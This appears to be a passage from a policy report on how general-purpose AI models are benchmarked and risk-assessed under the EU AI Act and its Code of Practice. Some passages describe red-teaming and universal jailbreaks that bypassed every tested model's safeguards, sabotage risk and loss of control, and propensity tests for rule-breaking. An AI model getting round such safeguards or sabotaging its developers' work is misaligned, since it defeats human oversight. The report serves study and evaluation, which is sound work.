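Weights based on observed use would replace the guess with data. But they are available only after release, and they count a request for a birthday poem as much as a question about an eviction unless somebody judges the stakes. They also depend on the model's own strengths. If programmers abandon A because it codes badly, legal work might grow to 90% of its use. A's score would then rise to 0.87 even though the model had not improved.

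The evaluator could also report the worst result, which is 0.60 for A and 0.70 for B. This protects users who depend on the weakest area, but the result gets worse as the evaluator divides the tasks more finely. If the evaluator splits only B's programming tasks by language, and B scores 0.95 in one language and 0.55 in a rare one, B's worst result drops below A's. Reporting the worst result therefore requires a fixed list of tasks, with enough questions in each that the lowest score isn't just bad luck.

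The profile seems the best basis for the weighted score and the lowest result, because anyone who has it can work out both. It would help if the provider also gave the point at which the ranking changes, since "A is better if more than 56% of your work is legal" is more useful to a buyer than either average.

### What followed HELM

HELM's successors became narrower. *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) introduced a lighter test of general capabilities, and the Stanford group moved subjects such as safety to separate leaderboards. HELM Capabilities, from March 2025, tests five abilities with one scenario each: general knowledge, reasoning, following instructions, dialogue and mathematics. It is cheaper to run and easier to read than the original grid. But its main score no longer shows how typing errors affect a model's performance or whether it performs equally well across dialects,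 which was a major reason for measuring everything on the same scenarios.

Even this small set of scenarios produced no clear winner among 22 models. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest average, at 0.679, mainly because it was good at mathematics. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came second with 0.674 and led on knowledge and reasoning. Palmyra-X-004 was the best at following instructions, and DeepSeek v3 was the best at dialogue. Gemini therefore led in only one of the five scenarios, and Claude would have tied its average by scoring 0.025 higher on any one of them.

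The scores can also depend on who runs the test. In Xu and colleagues' comparison of MMLU-Pro results, Qwen2.5-72B scored 55% in their own test, 51% on a second leaderboard and 72% on a third. Hobbhahn and colleagues recorded 71% for the same model, which would meet their 65% screening threshold for high-impact capabilities, while Xu and colleagues' 55% would not.

Scoring software causes some of these differences. Xu and colleagues found that the official script for the GPQA science test failed to recognise answers when models wrote the chosen letter in bold or added the text of the answer. In the mathematics test, a language model judged the answers, and the official instructions led it to misjudge long ones. The researchers rewrote the script, replaced the instructions and used three judges instead of one.

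HELM's leaderboards no longer keep up with the newest models. According to Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, HELM entered maintenance on 1 June 2026, and volunteers look after the code but will add no new evaluations to the leaderboards. Anyone can still use its software to run and inspect the tests. A provider that wants comparable figures for a current model will have to run the tests itself or rely on another evaluator, and the results may differ as they did for Qwen.

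### Does a test measure what its name suggests?

Even a carefully measured score is of little use if the test measures the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. A mathematics test written in difficult English, for example, has less construct validity because it partly measures reading. The problem is worse for general-purpose models because providers want to claim that their models have broad qualities such as reasoning or safety, which nobody can observe directly.

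*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) objects to treating a few influential benchmarks as measures of progress towards general ability, arguing that no finite set of tests can stand for ability in general. A benchmark is like a sample. The provider of the CV-screening product can describe the job applications it expects and draw a representative sample from them. There is no such list for "everything a language model might do", so adding more questions doesn't make the benchmark representative.

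The choice of tests may not matter much if they all rank models similarly, as the four benchmarks behind the capability score largely do. Hobbhahn and colleagues add that rankings often carry over from one benchmark to another, though the study they cite concerns image recognition. Such agreement is a good reason to use a few benchmarks to sort models into strong and weak. It does not answer the objection about general ability, because the correlation covers only tasks for which somebody has written a test. A model's rank in science and mathematics, for example, is weak evidence of how it will handle a tenant's scanned letter in Polish.

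In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how benchmark designers deal with validity. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for terms such as "benchmark" and "language model", and 2,189 matched. A language model and then 29 expert reviewers removed unsuitable papers, and the reviewers answered a fixed set of questions about the remaining 445.

About 78% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but almost half of those definitions were of disputed concepts such as harmlessness. Only 53% offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. One in eight drew its questions only from datasets that were easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger of this with AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. The exam uses numbers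 that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score is weak evidence of how well a language model handles large numbers, which such models struggle with.

The review is good evidence of what researchers report, but it does not test whether any of the 445 benchmarks is valid. Some of the answers required judgement, and two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The search would also have missed tests that companies use internally.

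A more direct check is whether tests of the same quality agree. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They set aside eight benchmarks that had technical problems or showed too little difference between models, then compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models. Two benchmarks that both measure bias should produce more similar rankings than one that measures knowledge and one that measures reasoning.

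Benchmarks for the same safety quality, such as bias or refusal, often ranked models differently. Knowledge benchmarks agreed with reasoning benchmarks about as well as benchmarks within each group agreed with one another, so a provider that reports both may be reporting nearly the same thing twice. When the researchers analyzed scoring format and subject together, sharing a format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a subject. When they grouped formats only by whether a language model scored the test, sharing a subject no longer predicted similar rankings.

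BBQ, a widely used test of bias, may partly measure reasoning ability. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ follows reasoning benchmarks more closely than it follows other bias benchmarks. Providers often report BBQ as their only measure of bias, so a new model could appear less biased because its reasoning has improved.

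These results have some innocent explanations. Bias may consist of several separate qualities, in which case good tests of it should disagree. Desai and colleagues did not control for general ability, which may make knowledge and reasoning look more alike than they are. The tests for one pair of qualities worked as intended. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and tests of the two errors, answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, gave clearly different rankings. Assessors who report a refusal score should therefore also report over-refusal.

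In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the JRC (2025) reviewed the wider criticism of benchmarks in about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024, more than half of them from 2023 or later. They started with well-cited critical papers, then followed both the works those papers cited and the works that cited them. They group the problems under nine headings, which include poor documentation of the data, weak construct validity, commercial incentives and deliberate manipulation of results. They also criticise testing a model only once, usually on text alone, when people use it repeatedly and with other software.

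Because the reviewers looked for criticism of benchmarks, their review can show what goes wrong but not how often. Their conclusion is still important for the AI Act, which relies on benchmarks to classify models and to judge the accuracy of high-risk systems. They want regulators to examine benchmarks as closely as models and to hold them to the same standards of transparency and fairness.

### How much of a score is chance

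Even a valid test gives an uncertain result if it has few questions. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

and the true score lies within about 1.96 standard errors of the measured one, at 95% confidence. GPQA-diamond has 198 questions, so for a score of 0.45 the standard error is √(0.45 × 0.55 / 198) = 0.035, and the interval is about ±7 points, from 38% to 52%.

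That is wider than the five-point gain that would put the invented model over the illustrative threshold for high-impact capabilities. In Hobbhahn and colleagues' data, a five-point loss would drop a real model, Qwen2.5-72B, below that threshold. Narrowing the interval to ±2.5 points would require around 1,500 questions. The interval would be even wider for the 50 coding tasks that they suggest taking from SWE-bench Verified, at ±14 points for a score of 50%.

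The law could define the threshold by these 198 questions, just as a driving test uses a fixed set of manoeuvres. The only uncertainty would then be how much the model's answers vary between runs, and averaging three runs would reduce it. But the classification would describe only the model's performance on those questions. If the score is supposed to represent scientific ability more broadly, repeating the same questions does not reduce the uncertainty about whether the model would have done better or worse on another 198.

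Comparing two models on the same questions is more precise, since both answer the same easy and hard ones. Suppose the models differ on 30 of the 198 questions, with the first model right on 20 and the second right on 10. The first leads by 5 points, with an interval of about ±5.4 points. Treating the two results as independent would give almost ±10. Even the narrower interval includes zero, so the lead could still be due to chance.

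### Leaked, saturated and faulty questions

Random error shrinks as the number of questions grows, but other errors remain, such as those caused by contamination, where test questions or their answers were in the model's training data. Suppose a model can solve 60% of problems of a certain kind, but a fifth of the test questions were in its training data and it gets 95% of those right. It will score 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 67%. A larger test with the same share of leaked questions would give the same inflated score with a smaller margin of error.

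Models are particularly likely to have seen public benchmark questions during training because developers collect training text from the web. Bean and colleagues found that 38% of benchmarks reuse earlier benchmarks or human exams, which increases that likelihood. New or secret questions reduce the risk, but outsiders cannot check secret questions for mistakes.

Faulty questions make it harder to notice that a benchmark is saturated, because the highest score a model can reach by answering correctly may be well below 100%. If 6% of the official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 94%. Hobbhahn and colleagues' rule for retiring saturated benchmarks would therefore let the regulator lower the maximum score to allow for faulty questions. Without this adjustment, a regulator could keep using a test on which the best models differ only in how often they reproduce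 its mistakes.

SWE-bench Verified has had both leaked and faulty problems. Each of its 500 problems has a set of tests that check whether the model's repair works. When OpenAI stopped recommending the benchmark in February 2026, it published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training.

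The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI picked, which were ones that models did badly on and so were more likely to be broken. That is still about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. If the tests for these problems rejected every correct solution except the original programmer's, a model that had never seen the answers could not be expected to score much above 84%. A higher score might then be a sign of memory rather than skill. Bad tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, so an assessor cannot correct a published score without checking the individual problems.

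### From test scores to real work

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how models perform in tests and how they perform in practice. The design of most benchmarks makes this gap likely. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the benchmarks they reviewed used complete real-world tasks, while 41% used at least some artificial ones, such as questions about invented conversations. Only 31% of the papers compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting.

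A model that scores well on single questions may still do poor work on long tasks. If a model gets 90% of legal questions right and a contract review involves 20 such questions, it will get all of them right in only 12% of reviews, assuming its errors are independent. A lawyer who checks the draft may catch most of the mistakes, so the final review could be much better than the 12% figure suggests. But checking takes time, and the firm gains nothing from using the model if checking takes longer than doing the review unaided.

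A law firm can test whether a model helps with contract review by having its lawyers review a random half of their contracts with the model and the rest without it, then comparing the time taken and the errors that remain. The provider of a general-purpose model could run similar trials for a few common uses and publish the results alongside its benchmark scores. If models with better scores also saved the lawyers more time, buyers would have a reason to trust the scores for legal work, but they would still need evidence for other uses.

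## Identifying, estimating and accepting risks when uses are unknown

A trial with lawyers can show whether a model helps with contract review, but not whether somebody will use the same model to break into a hospital's computers. If the model carries systemic risk, its provider has to assess harms of this kind before release. Most of the relevant providers have agreed to do so by following the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The chapter contains ten commitments, which are numbered differently in the earlier drafts that some studies cite. It starts from large-scale harms and works back to the model, whereas the AI Act's process for high-risk systems starts from a product's purpose.

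### The framework and the full assessment

A provider that signs the chapter first writes a Safety and Security Framework. In this document, the provider explains when it will test its models, how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, who is responsible, and which safeguards each level of risk would require. It also forecasts when a future model will exceed the highest risk level its models have reached so far. The provider must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the condition for systemic risk, and at least two weeks before release. Notification can come before training, so the provider may be deciding how to judge a model that does not exist yet.

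During development, the provider runs light, often automated tests at points it has chosen, such as each doubling of training compute. Before release it carries out a full assessment in four steps:

1. It identifies the systemic risks and writes scenarios for each.
2. It analyses each risk by gathering information, testing the model, and modelling and estimating the harm.
3. It decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.
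4. If the answer is no, it adds safeguards and starts again.

This is a lot of work for one model, and the drafters meant it for few companies. In a statement included in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, the chairs say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties.

### Four fixed risks and an open search

Every provider that follows the chapter has to assess four risks:

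- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm:** the model makes it much easier to build or use such weapons, or makes an attack or accident worse.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large and sophisticated attacks, for example by finding software flaws automatically.
- **Harmful manipulation:** somebody uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.
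- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.

A provider cannot exclude one of these risks by declaring that its model is for office work, so the Code does not depend on an intended use.

The provider must also search for other systemic risks. It starts from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The examples it has to draw on range from major accidents and discrimination to the concentration of power and the welfare of animals and other non-human beings. For each possible risk, the provider considers where it could come from. The sources listed in the chapter are 14 capabilities, such as long-term planning, 10 propensities, such as discriminatory bias, and 13 circumstances, including the model's access to tools, the number of its users, and the number and motivation of people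 who might misuse it.

Considering who can access a model and how much control its developer keeps brings use back into the assessment. Suppose two companies have models that are equally good at finding software flaws. One gives access only to security firms it has checked, and the other lets anyone download the model. The second company cannot see what people do with its model or stop them from removing the safeguards.

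A candidate risk also has to meet the Act's definition of systemic risk, which requires that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. This requirement excludes more risks than the long list of examples suggests. If thousands of employers screened applicants with one biased model, the effect could spread at scale, but the provider could argue that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities because much weaker models are biased too. The chapter treats wide use as a contributing characteristic, which can strengthen the case for including a risk but cannot replace this requirement. Counting a model's users, as Röttger and colleagues propose, would therefore not by itself bring hiring discrimination into the assessment.

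### What the four risks leave out

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by independent experts, covers a wider range of harms. Its section on malicious use includes fraud, blackmail and sexual images made without consent, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Its section on malfunctions includes flawed code, misleading medical advice and loss of control, according to ASIS International's *2026 International Safety Report*. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the review also covers early signs of lower demand for beginners in creative jobs and of weaker critical thinking among people who depend on AI tools.

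| Harm in the 2026 review | Among the Code's four risks? | Among its examples for the open search? |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud, blackmail, non-consensual images | No | Illegal content and such images |
| Influence on people's beliefs | If it targets large populations or important decision-makers | Democratic processes |
| Misleading medical advice | No | Only as false content |
| Loss of control | Yes | Not needed |
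| Fewer jobs for beginners | No | Economic security |
| Weaker critical thinking | No | Not named |

Most harms outside the four risks are common, and each case does limited damage. They depend heavily on who uses the model and for what, so they are the hardest to assess without an intended use. Bad medical advice, for example, matters more in a symptom checker than in a tool for writing novels. The four risks generally depend less on the product, so they are a sensible minimum for the model's provider to assess. But they are a poor guide to where most harm occurs today, because they are mostly severe events that may never happen.

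### From a scenario to an estimate

The provider next writes scenarios that describe how each risk could lead to harm. Under the Code, the provider decides how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, recommends specifying the attacker, the weaknesses the attacker exploits, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the likely impact. For example, a scenario could describe criminals who use a model to exploit a flaw in accounting software, enter the networks of small manufacturers, encrypt their files and demand a ransom.

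Suppose that criminals make 200 such attempts a year, that 5% succeed without the model and 8% with it, and that each success costs the victim €2 million.

added harm = attempts × (success rate with the model − success rate without it) × loss per success

200 × (0.08 − 0.05) × €2 million = €12 million a year

The provider can investigate the success rate before release by testing how much the model helps with each stage. It can look up ransom payments and repair costs. But the number of attempts depends on who will use the model and what they will do with it. If that number could be anywhere from 100 to 1,000, the added harm could be anywhere from €6 million to €60 million. For the CV-screening product, the corresponding factor was the number of applicants, and its customers could have supplied that number.

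The calculation also assumes that the model doesn't attract new attackers. If the model doubled the number of attempts from 200 to 400, expected losses would rise from €20 million to €64 million, an increase of €44 million. A provider that tested only the model's effect on success rates would have estimated an increase of €12 million.

The Code requires providers to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk with state-of-the-art methods, but it does not require a calculation like this one. Providers may express the result as a number, a range or a word, and the chapter's own examples include the score "moderate". That word could describe either end of the range above, and a reader would not learn from it what the provider had assumed about the number of attackers.

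### Nine models of cyberattacks

The non-profit SaferAI has tried to fill in such formulas with evidence. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the general method, which combines scenarios with numerical estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states.

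Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success and the damage per success. An attack has several steps, such as entering a network and gaining wider access within it, and every step has to succeed:

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(step n, given step n − 1)

Small improvements at each step of an attack produce a larger increase in its overall chance of success. If an attack has five steps and the attacker has an 80% chance of succeeding at each, the whole attack succeeds 33% of the time. At 90% per step, it succeeds 59% of the time.

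The researchers first estimate every factor for attackers who do not use AI, based on incident data and case studies. Experts then estimate how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve a particular benchmark task. The tasks come from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench, which uses real flaws that companies have paid people to find. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. The experts discuss their differences and estimate again. Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation draws a value for each factor from one expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution of possible annual losses.

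Nine of the 43 experts the researchers approached took part, and they covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. According to SaferAI's LessWrong post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, this took eight weeks and cost $10,000. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers replaced the panel with Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five different security experts. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

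By the models' estimates, the AI of late 2025 increased expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing. None of the four factors drove the increase in all seven. The estimates fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which lowered the average by removing some of the rare, very large losses, so at least part of the fall is probably an artefact of the method.

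The human panel disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues note that this may be because a probability cannot exceed 1. Still, the pattern fits the invented example, where the number of attempts was the largest source of uncertainty. The simulated experts were also less reliable on quantities. Their probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but some of their quantities were up to 70% lower. For the ransomware scenario, the two panels' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

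### What a computer worm could cost

Halstead and Righetti (2026), of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), study a single threat in more depth in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. A worm is a program that spreads by itself from computer to computer. They estimate that the two most damaging worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, which appeared in 2017, cost roughly $1 billion and $10 billion. Both relied on attack tools leaked from the US National Security Agency. Halstead and Righetti think the main obstacle to more such attacks is that few people can develop tools this powerful, which they call elite exploits.

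Security experts and forecasters with strong records answered a survey between July 2025 and January 2026, with 17 to 21 people in each round. The respondents assumed that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months, and that anyone could download the model without safeguards. The median expert then put the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 at 41%, about 3.5 times the figure without this advance in AI. The median forecaster's estimate tripled to 15%.

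The study also multiplied estimates of attackers' ability, their willingness to attack and the resulting damage. This gave an increase in expected damage of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year for the first major worm alone. Within each group of respondents, the top of the 90% interval for expected damage was between 10 and 100 times the bottom. Respondents disagreed in particular about how willing states would be to launch a worm and how capable mid-level attackers were.

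Estimates of harm from worms can at least be compared with past worms, but the largest harms may have no precedent. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page lists a companion report, also from July 2026, on blackouts that affect around 100 million people for a week. No recorded cyberattack on a power grid has caused even a thousandth of that disruption. Biological attacks pose a similar difficulty, although *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* proposes a simulation-based score for how much a language model adds to that threat.

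### Are the numbers falsely precise?

Numbers like these can look more certain than they are. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge this and ask readers to treat their numbers as a guide to the order of magnitude. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures for now.

A commenter on SaferAI's post raises a more basic objection, that multiplying many narrow estimates can miss the most important considerations. For example, more attackers may appear if a type of attack proves profitable, and companies may strengthen their defences if they start losing a lot of money. SaferAI's models include neither effect, because they treat the factors as independent and hold defences constant. The commenter would instead ask experts directly how much damage they expect, so that the experts can take everything into account. Otherwise, the experts' agreement on narrow questions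 may hide their disagreement with the model that combines the answers.

SaferAI replies that experts find narrow questions easier to answer, and that a broad question lets each expert imagine a different scenario. Unlike a single total, a breakdown also shows which step of an attack contributes most to the risk. But SaferAI concedes that it has not compared the two approaches or checked its models against real incidents.

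The worm study suggests that direct questions have problems too. Without any advance in AI, the experts' answers about a $10 billion attack implied expected losses of about $2.4 billion a year. When asked about the total damage from all data-damaging worms, the median expert expected $15 billion. The second question also covers smaller worms, but Halstead and Righetti think the largest attacks should account for most of the damage. They consider the higher figure implausible, since major worms have cost only about $1 billion a year on average since 2009. Nobody would have noticed the inconsistency if the experts had answered only the second question.

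SaferAI's main precedent is nuclear safety. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its first probabilistic study of reactor accidents, and in 1979 it partly rejected the findings after heavy criticism. Yet the study had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the disasters regulators had concentrated on, and the 1979 Three Mile Island accident began with such events. The regulator later set a limit for reactor core damage of less than one case per 10,000 years of operation.

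The comparison supports publishing rough estimates, but not treating them as being as reliable as reactor statistics. Engineers know what a reactor is for and how it is built, and its valves do not adapt to exploit past failures, as people misusing a model can. For a general-purpose model, the estimates are most useful for finding the assumption that changes the result most. They are too imprecise for a regulator to determine whether the added harm is €12 million or €20 million.

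### Thresholds based on capability

Most developers set thresholds for what a model can do instead of estimating harm. When a model reaches a threshold, the company has to apply stronger safeguards. According to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the number of companies with safety frameworks more than doubled that year, to at least 12. OpenAI has "High" and "Critical" thresholds, and Google DeepMind has called its thresholds "critical capability levels" since 2024.

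One of OpenAI's thresholds, which SaferAI quotes, is whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. A company can test for this without guessing how many people will try to create such a threat, which helps when uses are unknown. However, assessors may disagree about what is meaningful. The threshold also doesn't show how much harm would follow if a model crossed it, or how much of that harm a safeguard would prevent.

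Anthropic's original policy worked in a similar way. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy matched capability levels with required safeguards and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time. A later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model if its capabilities were far enough below the next threshold, or if it had crossed the threshold but the stronger safeguards were ready. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.1 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from April, has main sections on a safety roadmap and risk reports, and moves its notes on the old safety levels to an appendix.

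The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) calls on Anthropic to reverse what it describes as a retreat from the commitment to pause, and to replace its qualitative thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk. The index also finds that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules about who decides.

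The worm study shows how an estimate of harm can support a capability threshold. It finds that enabling a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop elite exploits could add billions of dollars in damage a year. A provider could adopt that ability as its threshold, test a model for it without knowing who the hackers will be, and cite the estimate to justify the threshold.

### How developers and outsiders reach a verdict

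It can be unclear whether a model has crossed even a fairly precise threshold. Halstead and Righetti compared their threshold with what Anthropic had reported about Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026 that Anthropic initially gave only to selected organisations. An elite exploit has to work remotely, require no action by the victim, give extensive control over the computer and affect software on more than 10 million systems. No single reported attack met all four conditions. One met the first three, but it targeted FreeBSD, an operating system that too few servers use to meet the fourth.

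The evidence also came from the developer's own experts, who had large computing budgets, whereas the threshold concerns moderately skilled hackers working alone. Halstead and Righetti cannot rule out that a downloadable version without safeguards would cross that threshold. Their survey respondents had expected AI to reach it around 2030.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) uses a different kind of argument for the risk that the company's own models might sabotage its work. It describes the threat and then argues against it claim by claim. It first gives reasons to expect little danger, including experience with earlier models, the incentives that training creates, and the difficulty researchers have had in producing subtly misaligned models even on purpose. It then cites tests of the models themselves to support the claims that they have no dangerous, coherent goals and misbehave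 only to a limited extent in particular contexts.

The second claim matters more for a new model, because experience with its predecessors becomes less relevant as abilities grow. Laying out the argument as separate claims lets a critic challenge a particular one, which a score of "moderate" would not. But neither claim includes a probability of sabotage, so a reader still has to judge whether the remaining risk is low enough.

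### Risk tiers and safety margins

The Code's method for accepting risks is similar to the developers' thresholds. For each of the four fixed risks, the provider must define measurable tiers based on capability, and may also include propensities or estimates of harm. At least one tier must be above any the model has reached, so that the provider decides in advance what would count as more dangerous. For other risks, the provider may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

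The provider must then add a safety margin to allow for tests that understated the model's ability, improvements after the assessment, and safeguards that people get around. Suppose a tier begins when a model completes half of a set of laboratory-planning tasks. The provider's earlier models gained up to 15 percentage points after release, as users found better prompts and tools. With a margin of 15 points, a new model that completes 38% of the tasks counts as having reached the tier.

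The chapter does not specify how large the margin should be or how much harm is acceptable. The provider chooses the tiers, the margin and the criterion, and has to justify all three. In the ransomware example, the provider could define losses of €12 million a year as acceptable, although they would fall on manufacturers that had no say in the decision. To limit this conflict of interest, the Code separates responsibilities within the company. A provider can meet this requirement by assigning the monitoring of risk management to an executive who does not also run research or product development.

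If the risks are acceptable, the provider may proceed. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. It could filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests or give access only to users it has checked. In the ransomware scenario, restricting access might be the most informative safeguard, because the provider would then have some idea of how many people could make an attempt.

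### The Model Report

The provider explains its decision to the AI Office in a Safety and Security Model Report, which is due by the time the model goes on the market. It can submit the full report up to 15 business days late if it has already sent an interim version with the main justification and the AI Office thinks the provider is acting in good faith.

The report describes the model, how the provider intends it to behave and how the provider expects people to use it. It contains the risk estimates and all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. It also compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers bring out the model's full abilities. The AI Office should therefore be able to see when a low estimate depends entirely on the model refusing requests. The public may see only a summary, and only where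 publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

Some duties are lighter for a model that is at least as safe as a "safe reference model". A reference model must meet several conditions, including that the provider knows it well. It can meet the first condition by having been on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025, so an older model can qualify without having gone through the full assessment. The word "safe" in a Model Report may therefore mean only that the new model adds no risk compared with an old one.

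The provider also has to explain its uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model, and state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. In the ransomware example, each attempt adds an expected €60,000 of harm. If the provider had set its limit at €30 million a year, the risk would stop being acceptable at 500 attempts a year. The provider could not have known the number of attempts before release, but it could state in the report that it would have to reassess the risk if attempts reached 500 a year.

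## Testing a model for dangerous capabilities and tendencies

Before release, a provider can test how much its model would help criminals, though it cannot know how many will try to use it. The Code of Practice requires such tests for each systemic risk the provider has identified, and the results help determine which risk tier the model has reached. Samwald and colleagues list question sets, agent tasks, red-teaming and trials with human participants among the possible methods. They also require open-ended testing, which may reveal behaviour nobody had thought to look for.

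### What each kind of test can show

Question sets test what a model knows. They cost little to run, and an assessor can repeat them on every new version of the model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models already outperform experts on some biology benchmarks. But these benchmarks mostly contain factual questions and short tasks, written in an expert's vocabulary. They cannot show whether a beginner would ask the right question, notice a wrong answer or have the manual skill to follow a correct one.

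In agent tasks, evaluators give the model tools and a goal and record how far it gets by itself. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, uses "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the model must find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time. Each exercise tests only a few skills, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated company networks in which the model must carry out a long chain of steps. Success shows that the model can complete these tasks without help under test conditions, but not how much it would help a skilled human attacker.

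In red-teaming, specialists try to provoke harmful behaviour, usually by getting round a model's safeguards. One success proves that a weakness exists, but the value of a failed attempt depends on who tried and for how long. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that AISI could bypass the safeguards of every system it tested, but that its experts needed longer to find a universal jailbreak in successive models, with the time rising from minutes to several hours. A universal jailbreak is a trick that defeats a model's safety rules in general. The increase is progress, but a few hours of expert work would not stop a determined group, and anyone can copy a jailbreak once someone publishes it.

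Uplift trials compare people who have the model with people who do not. They come closest to measuring the risk of misuse, because the results reflect the user's mistakes as well as the model's. But they are slow and expensive, and participants have to work on a safe substitute for the dangerous task.

Propensity tests put the model in a situation where it could misbehave and record how often it does. For example, the tester might set a task that is much easier to finish by breaking a rule. The resulting rate applies to the situations the tester has thought of.

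### Why a model's failure is weak evidence of safety

Success at a dangerous task shows that a model can do it, but failure may be due to chance. Suppose a model succeeds at a simulated attack in 5% of attempts, each independent of the others. Ten test runs will all fail about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), but an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 99% chance of at least one success. Even after ten failures in a row, the true success rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

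The tester may also have stopped the model too early. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on each of its shorter hacking tasks so that it can compare results over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this understates what models can do. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks within the limit, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed it. On the cyber ranges, models were still making progress at 100 million tokens.

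A later version of the same model may succeed where the tested one failed. In April 2026, Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI warned at the time that the failure did not show the model was bad at industrial attacks, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. By May, a newer version had completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

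### What good elicitation requires

Elicitation means trying to bring out a model's full ability during testing. Testers can give the model more computing time, better tools or clearer instructions, or train it further on the kind of task in the test. The Code requires state-of-the-art elicitation and sets two minimum conditions.

Testers have to be at least as good at drawing out dangerous capabilities and tendencies as the attackers in the provider's own risk scenario. If the scenario involves criminals who could retrain a downloadable model, it isn't enough to test the model while it still refuses harmful requests. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) criticises Meta for testing whether Llama 3 would comply with harmful requests without allowing for users removing the safeguards, which they can do cheaply.

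Second, the test has to match the expected use of the model, including the tools it will have. A general-purpose model has no intended purpose to define that use, so under the Code the provider considers the products that it or others plan to build on the model and how companies already use similar models. This should cover most ordinary products, but not new kinds invented after release.

### A biology trial with 153 beginners

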